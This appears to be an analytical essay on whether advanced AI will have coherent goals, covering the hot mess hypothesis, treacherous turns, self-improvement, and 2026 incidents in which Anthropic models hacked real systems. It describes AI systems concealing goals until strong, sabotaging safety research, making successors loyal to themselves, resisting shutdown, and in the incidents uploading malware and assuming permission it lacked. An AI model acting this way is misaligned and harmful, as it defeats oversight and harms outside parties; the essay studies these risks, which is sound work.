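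John Wentworth and David Lorell made a stronger reply later in 2023, in a post called *Why Not Subagents?* They argued that agents with gaps often have a reason to close them. Imagine an AI that manages a forest and cares about both timber and wildlife but has no rate of exchange between them. Next year it will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would cost a unit of timber and gain three of wildlife, and the other would cost a unit of wildlife and gain three of timber. Without an exchange rate, it may refuse either offer. If it commits itself now to accepting whichever one comes, it gains on average

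0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

unit of timber and the same of wildlife. It is better off on both counts, and from then on it behaves as though it had an exchange rate.

This gives an AI a motive to make its preferences more complete if it can plan ahead and commit to future choices, but it doesn't show that the AI will make them fully complete. Thornley has since proposed creating gaps in an AI's preferences on purpose, so that it would not give anything up to prevent its own shutdown. If that worked, the AI could be very capable without having the drive to stay switched on that Omohundro predicted.

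### Is it worth being impossible to exploit?

Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to predict behaviour. He finds a different flaw in the first step, which concerns the continuity rule. An agent that breaks this rule might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, even one in a trillion. That may look foolish, but it isn't a certain loss, and nobody has found a money pump that would guarantee such an agent a loss.

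His objections to the second step matter more for forecasting. Company boards operate under intense competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. In theory, a rival could exploit this cycle to take money from the board repeatedly. Boards still vote, presumably because such exploitation is rare or because voting has other advantages.

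An AI might have similar reasons to tolerate inconsistency. A weakness that nobody exploits does it no harm, and a fraudster could take its money by lying to it even if its preferences were consistent. The effort of removing every inconsistency might also be better spent on something else, such as understanding the stock market. And complete consistency may be impossible to compute. A plan with 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10³⁰ versions, so no AI could compare them all one by one.

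Yudkowsky had already accepted the last point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), his fullest account of the argument, where he wrote that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He suggested that this might make little difference to us. If a powerful AI is going in circles because working out how to avoid them is too hard, people probably won't notice the circles either, so the AI will look consistent to them.

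Bales allows a weaker conclusion. Competition and training will probably push AI towards consistency in the situations it meets most often, especially where people could exploit inconsistency. It might then behave like an expected-utility maximiser in most dealings with humans, while remaining inconsistent elsewhere. This is a forecast about a tendency, which observations of real systems can support or count against.

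### The hot mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher who later joined Anthropic, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the *hot mess* theory. He noted that people are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. If the theory is true, a superintelligent AI is unlikely to pursue one wrong goal with perfect consistency.

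To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 entries, made up of animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well one fixed set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

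Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. They may have found it harder to understand what more intelligent creatures are trying to do. He suggested that a crow may be as consistent as a sea anemone but do many more things that puzzle us.

He also saw that a less coherent agent could be more effective. The ability an agent can use toward a goal is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 100 that applies only a fifth of it has 20 units to use, while an agent with an ability of 10 that applies half has 5. So even if the raters were right about every entry, the survey doesn't show that smarter agents would be less dangerous.

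### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same question many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. A model that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias but a variance of 9. A model that says 11 or 15 equally often averages 13, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 4 and its average squared error is 13.

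The researchers then calculated what they call error incoherence:

error incoherence = variance ÷ error

The figure is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 4/13, or about 31 per cent, for the third. They associated a low figure with an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and a high one with an AI that causes industrial accidents.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, usually at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and for software, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

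Their most robust finding was that errors became less consistent with longer reasoning or more actions. Long reasoning often reflects a hard question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The effect of size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while on the hardest questions they became somewhat less so, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger of these models got closer on average, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers took this to mean that the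 models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence. Averaging four independent answers from the model that answers 11 or 15 cuts the variance from 4 to 1 and leaves the bias unchanged. The error falls from 13 to 10, and the incoherence from 31 to 10 per cent. As with von Neumann's voting, mistakes shared by all the answers remain. Averaging also helps little when an AI acts in the world and cannot undo its actions.

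### What scattered answers reveal about goals

The forum user RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the researchers had given "incoherence" a technical meaning and then drawn conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. Their measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 100 per cent, even though it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

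RobertM also thought the paper's summary was misleading about the effect of model size. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family of models, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

One of the researchers agreed in the comments that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and that the term "coherence" had caused confusion. The measure concerned only how consistent a model's errors are across attempts. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, a description that fits their data better.

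*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about long reasoning. On many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning no matter who was answering, and the result would reflect the questions much more than AI. This is a good alternative explanation for the multiple-choice results, but it doesn't affect the practical lesson that a model's mistakes after long reasoning are hard to predict.

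A more serious problem for the conclusion about risk is that the experiments may not have been able to detect a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers because they could not otherwise measure bias, and they believed that the models had been trained to give those answers. But an AI with a harmful goal might have no reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. The safety questions are more relevant. When asked one about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every attempt, which suggests that it had no settled view, or at least none that it stated consistently. But an AI's answer to a question about shutdown may be a poor guide to what it would do.

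The researchers acknowledged that training towards the wrong target would change their conclusions. A more capable model gets closer to the target its training rewards, which reduces its variance and the part of its bias that comes from missing that target, but not the gap between the target and what people actually wanted. They therefore expected this gap to account for most of the error in very capable models trained towards the wrong target. This part of their analysis supports the older worry about misspecified goals.

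The models they tested also date from 2025, and the best systems can now complete much longer tasks, as measured by METR's time horizons. These systems' remaining failures could still be inconsistent, since a time horizon measures how often agents fail, not how consistent their failures are.

### Being better than people is enough

A different reply to the hot mess theory accepts that advanced AI will make many mistakes, and denies that this matters much. In a conflict, an AI needs to be better than its opponents and does not need to be ideal. Chess players express this with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

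1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 99 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between their ratings, so the stronger player's distance from perfect play does not affect the prediction. New chess programs regularly beat older ones, which shows that the older ones made mistakes. Those older programs still beat every human player, because people could not find the mistakes in time to exploit them.

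Commenters on RobertM's post made the same point about humanity. One wrote that an anthill's interests will not count for long next to people. People don't need consistent preferences to destroy an anthill. Bales's three-person board could have cyclic preferences about where to build a car park and still pave over one.

But people may still find weaknesses in a system with superhuman ability. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It found that KataGo often failed to detect that an opponent was slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Yudkowsky is therefore too quick to suggest that people won't see a powerful AI's lapses, because they can use other machines to search for them.

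Pelrine could exploit the flaw because KataGo made the same mistake repeatedly. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls consistent errors like this bias and random ones variance. An opponent can't plan around random mistakes, so an AI whose errors were mostly variance might be harder to outwit than one with a few fixed blind spots, though its errors might also ruin its own plans.

Relative competence is enough to support a modest form of Omohundro's argument about survival and resources. The chess robot must realise that it cannot win games while switched off, which takes only common sense, and it must be better at staying on than people are at stopping it. It must also care about future games and keep caring long enough to act. An AI that planned to deceive people or preserve its goals through many modifications would need to be more reliable, since a single mistake might expose it or change what it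 wanted.

Assuming only that an AI is better than people gives less support to the claim that even a slightly wrong goal would be catastrophic. That claim assumes that the AI pursues its goal to an extreme, where a small difference between what people asked for and what they wanted becomes enormous. An AI somewhat better than people at making paperclips could outcompete every other manufacturer without trying to turn the planet into paperclips. How far a real system would go depends on what it values and how powerful it is, and we can't infer either from the fact that it is better than people.

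This reply doesn't support the prediction that advanced AI will literally maximise expected utility, and people who worry about AI can drop it. Arguments about accidents never depended on it. For example, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The danger here comes from the AI's failure to reason well, and a reasoner closer to the ideal would be safer.

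## What follows if a misaligned AI makes mistakes?

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended, but it may pursue them badly. Some of the plans people fear would fail after one mistake, while others could succeed despite many. Mistakes can also make an AI more dangerous. In 2026 two of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers after wrongly concluding that those computers were part of a simulation.

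### Waiting until it can win

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. The reasoning runs:

1. Suppose that an AI has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want.
2. While it is weak, the developers can retrain it or switch it off if they find out, and then it will not achieve its goal.
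3. By its own standards, it therefore does better to cooperate for the time being.
4. Once the developers can no longer stop it, it has no further reason to cooperate. It strikes "without warning or provocation", a phrase from Bostrom's definition that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) quotes in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*.

If this is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals. John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared the argument to some religious philosophers' reply to the problem of evil, which is that people cannot infer from apparently pointless suffering that God has no good reason to allow it. Someone who fully accepts the treacherous turn may likewise hold that no amount of good behaviour could show that an AI is safe.

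That conclusion follows only if the AI conceals its goal perfectly. Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is hiding a harmful goal. If such an AI never gave itself away, a clean record would leave the figure at 20 per cent. If it had a 50 per cent chance of giving itself away each year, and a safe AI never did anything similar, the figure would fall to 11 per cent after one clean year and below 1 per cent after five.

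Goertzel expects a misaligned AI to slip up when it fakes human values. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes his argument that an AI with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". The entry calls such a slip a "sordid stumble". Goertzel also proposed studying AI systems that are still less capable than people, to learn when they turn on their makers.

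The comparison with lying is only partly convincing, because an AI that does its work well until it is strong has no elaborate story to maintain. But it has to judge when it is strong enough to act, and it may get this wrong. If many AIs were waiting, the first to act would probably be one that overestimated its chances, so people might see a failed attempt before they faced one that could succeed.

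Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, doubt that people would make good use of such a warning. Their essay *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers traced the fire's probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. Models have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the world responded with "a collective shrug". People could point out that the behaviour was rare, that the situations were contrived, and that the model might have been playing a role.

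Each such explanation may be reasonable. Suppose an AI with harmless goals makes so many other mistakes that it also has a 40 per cent chance each year of doing something that looks like a slip. Seeing one would raise the testers' estimate of the chance that the AI they are testing has a harmful goal only from 20 to 24 per cent. A year without one would lower it only to 17 per cent. General unreliability makes a harmful goal harder to detect, because the mistakes that would reveal it look like all the others.

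Retraining creates a similar difficulty because it may remove the goal that caused the slip or only the slip itself, and the developers see the same improvement either way. A treacherous turn can therefore succeed despite imperfect concealment, provided that people never both recognise a slip and act on it. This is still difficult for an AI that has to wait for years, but it depends on the people as much as on the AI.

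### Building a successor with the same goals

Bostrom and Omohundro expected an advanced AI to protect its goals as it improved itself. Löb's theorem makes this hard to prove even for a reasoner that never errs. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act.)

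In one of his examples, developers reward an AI for making paperclips. During training it always makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value bending metal rather than paperclips. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward formula. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. This is progress according to the formula but a disaster for the first AI's goals, and the two AIs now compete for metal.

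The first AI can copy the formula exactly, but this doesn't help, because the formula is not what it values. Its learned goals are spread across billions of weights that neither people nor the AI can read. Researchers have seen training produce the wrong goal in a simple game, where an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were always more chests than keys during training. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

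Salib argues that whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving AI takes rare expertise, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", while the AIs worked on alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first.

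In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 does most of its company's research, including the work of making its successor, Agent-5, follow the company's rules. Agent-4 isn't flawless, since the company finds circumstantial evidence that it has been sabotaging safety research. The scenario has two endings, which differ in what the company does with that evidence. In one of them, Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of making it follow the company's rules.

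Agent-4 has to be much more reliable than Salib's AI. Salib's AI only has to understand a fairly simple argument to hold back from building a successor. Agent-4 has to pass on its goals, which is a problem human researchers have not solved, although making a successor loyal to one existing system may be easier than giving it the full range of human values. A less capable AI might manage neither, and build a successor without noticing the risk. Its goals would then be lost, but nothing suggests that the new ones would be any better for people. The AI also couldn't count on undoing the change because, as Salib pointed out in a forum version of his paper, a successor with different goals would want to keep them.

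He also noted some safer ways for an AI to improve. Moving only to faster hardware would be less risky, though he thought even great speed might change the AI's priorities. Exact copies would share its goals, but they would become competitors if each valued only the metal it bent itself.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that holding back leaves the AI as it was. Companies will go on building better models and will retire the old ones, as Salib accepts. The AI's real choice may be between a successor that it helped to shape and one that it didn't. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of getting what it wants if it leaves the work to people, a 60 per cent chance through a successor that shares its goals, and none through one that does not. If *p* is its chance of passing on its goals, it does better to build the successor whenever

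p × 0.6 > 0.05

or whenever *p* is above about 8 per cent. An AI with poor prospects would gamble on a method that usually failed.

Salib suggests AIs might avoid this choice by cooperating with one another to obstruct human research. There is no sign so far of the levelling-off he predicted, and METR's November estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress suggests the opposite. This does not refute his reasoning, because current models may have no lasting goals to protect, but developers can't rely on reluctant AIs to slow progress.

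### How many tries each side gets

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people cannot do this with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods must work the first time they are used on a system that could defeat humanity.

Part of this argument doesn't require the AI to be reliable, because if everyone is dead, nobody can try again, however clumsy the AI was. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect no near misses. They argue in their essay that an AI able to kill everyone is not the sort that "makes clumsy mistakes" and gives people a last chance to shut it down. This claim does require the AI to be reliable, at least compared with the people defending against it.

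An AI that openly tried to take control and failed would probably not get another chance. Its developers would delete or retrain it, and other companies would look for the same behaviour in their own models. A fallible AI would therefore have a strong reason for caution. If it cared about the outcome, it might wait for better odds and meanwhile remain under human control.

But people have to survive every attempt. Suppose that ten AIs try in turn, each with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Each will probably fail, yet people have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten attempts. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, their own chance of surviving all ten would rise to about 81 per cent. They would learn nothing from a failure that nobody noticed, and the AI might lose nothing by it.

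Yudkowsky and Soares have little confidence that people would learn from an AI's mistakes. They note that the covid pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against the next one.

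The time people have to respond to a failed attempt also depends on how fast AIs improve. Suppose that AIs whose attempts usually failed would have to complete tasks four times as long before their attempts usually succeeded. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, people would have about seven months to see a failure, understand it and respond, which is less time than most countries need to pass a law.

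### Asking a superintelligence what is right

Some hopes for advanced AI depend on its reasoning well about ethics. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would predict how people's wishes would change under these conditions and act where the wishes agreed, so programmers would not have to supply a finished moral theory. Muehlhauser and Helm favoured a similar approach in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) because they thought that what people value is too complicated to write down directly.

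For this to work, the AI has to reach the right conclusions and act on them. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warned that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", which may not be what its programmers intended. Intelligence alone would not make it do what they intended. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another essay on the book's website, gives the example of a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined without becoming kinder. A misaligned AI could know exactly what people would want on reflection and have no interest in providing it.

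Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, warned in forum posts such as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that even a well-meaning AI might be much worse at philosophy than at science and engineering. Engineers can discover a mistake when something they built fails, but philosophers have no such test, and nobody can say exactly what makes philosophical reasoning good. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its arguments may teach it to be persuasive instead of right.

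A single mistaken premise could have enormous effects. Suppose an AI must choose between a future with a billion people whose lives each have a value of 100 and one with a trillion people whose lives each have a value of 1. The second future is ten times better if total value matters, but a hundred times worse if average value matters. An AI that was mistaken about which matters could choose the wrong future even if it calculated everything else perfectly.

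Extrapolated volition therefore requires an AI to be extremely reliable in a subject where nobody can check its answers. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. He wanted the AI to hold back where its predictions were uncertain or people's wishes conflicted, and he later advised against trying anything so complicated with the first advanced AI. These precautions are sensible, but an AI that is bad at philosophy may also be bad at recognising when it should be uncertain.

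Goertzel's *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI which starts with human-like values and repeatedly modifies itself will end up roughly where people would if they gradually increased their own intelligence. If so, the AI would need to be only about as reliable as we are. But people have made terrible moral mistakes, and they usually had time to correct them because nobody could act on one everywhere at once. METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that we can't yet count on AI to match even human reliability.

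### Mistakes that cause harm

Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers gave each model a fictional target and a secret to find, and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) and added a fourth in September, when it published an assessment of what had gone wrong.

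In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. For example, when security scanners examined its package, the model took them for part of the exercise.

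To find out whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as a sign of the real internet. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did once it had a plan that depended on the systems not being real.

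Another model, which Anthropic had not released, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When researchers replayed this part of the test, the model reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time. A majority vote among three independent copies would have been wrong more often, about 84 per cent of the time. In the terms of the hot mess research, most of this error was bias rather than variance, and the bias was towards continuing the task.

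A better reasoner with the same goals would probably have done less damage. When researchers inserted a line clearly stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route, though in 22 per cent of trials it looked for a simulated way to do it. The unreleased model always stopped its attack when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. In the incident itself, it stopped after recognising a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

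Mistaken beliefs do not explain all of the models' behaviour. When Mythos 5 had stronger evidence at one decision point, the share of trials in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often. Anthropic calls this recklessness. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. When researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 behaved better in one respect, because it tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, though a fault in the test equipment prevented it.

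The models did not conceal their actions, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, so these were not treacherous turns. But the incidents show how people can explain away a warning. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on those statements. A monitoring program would probably have made the same mistake, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the activity as harmless.

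Anthropic now calls the incidents "valuable warning shots". It investigated them far more thoroughly than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted, but it could not do what NASA did after the Apollo fire, and it found no single root cause. One likely contributor was that Anthropic left out training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company had suspected that these exercises made models lazy, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

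In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.
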